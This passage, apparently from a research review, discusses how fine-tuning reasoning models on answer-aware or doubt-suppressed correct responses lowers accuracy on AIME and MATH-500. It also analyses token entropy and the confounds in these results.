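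They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind.

| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Correct, written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Both training sets contained only correct responses, so the filter could not have detected the problem. STaR's hints may carry a similar risk, because the model writes its reasoning after seeing the answer.

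The two sets also differed greatly in length, so the missing doubts may not be the only cause. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) removed doubt more directly, by telling models not to express it and then training them on their correct responses. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. These percentages are consistent with a 30-problem test, on which the drops would be only two and four problems.

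Kim and colleagues also penalised the markers during reinforcement learning, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is better evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, but the penalty also shortened the responses.

On-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher sees the solution, had a similar effect. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by about 41% in relative terms for the DeepSeek model, 12% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. The same kind of training had worked well on chemistry questions, but those came from only six main types. In experiments with up to 128 mathematics problems, it quickly raised scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. The model did worse on unfamiliar problems, especially when the training set was small, so a test set that resembles the training questions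 could miss the damage.

The DeepSeek model's average token entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 nats during self-distillation. The missing markers explain little of this fall. They averaged 1.34 nats but made up only 1.4% of tokens, so removing all of them would lower the average by about 0.014 nats, roughly a tenth of the fall. The rest of the text also became more predictable, while accuracy on unfamiliar problems fell. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%, but entropy barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.099 nats. Kim and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy, so we can't tell from the entropy figures how much either model's confidence in its answers changed.
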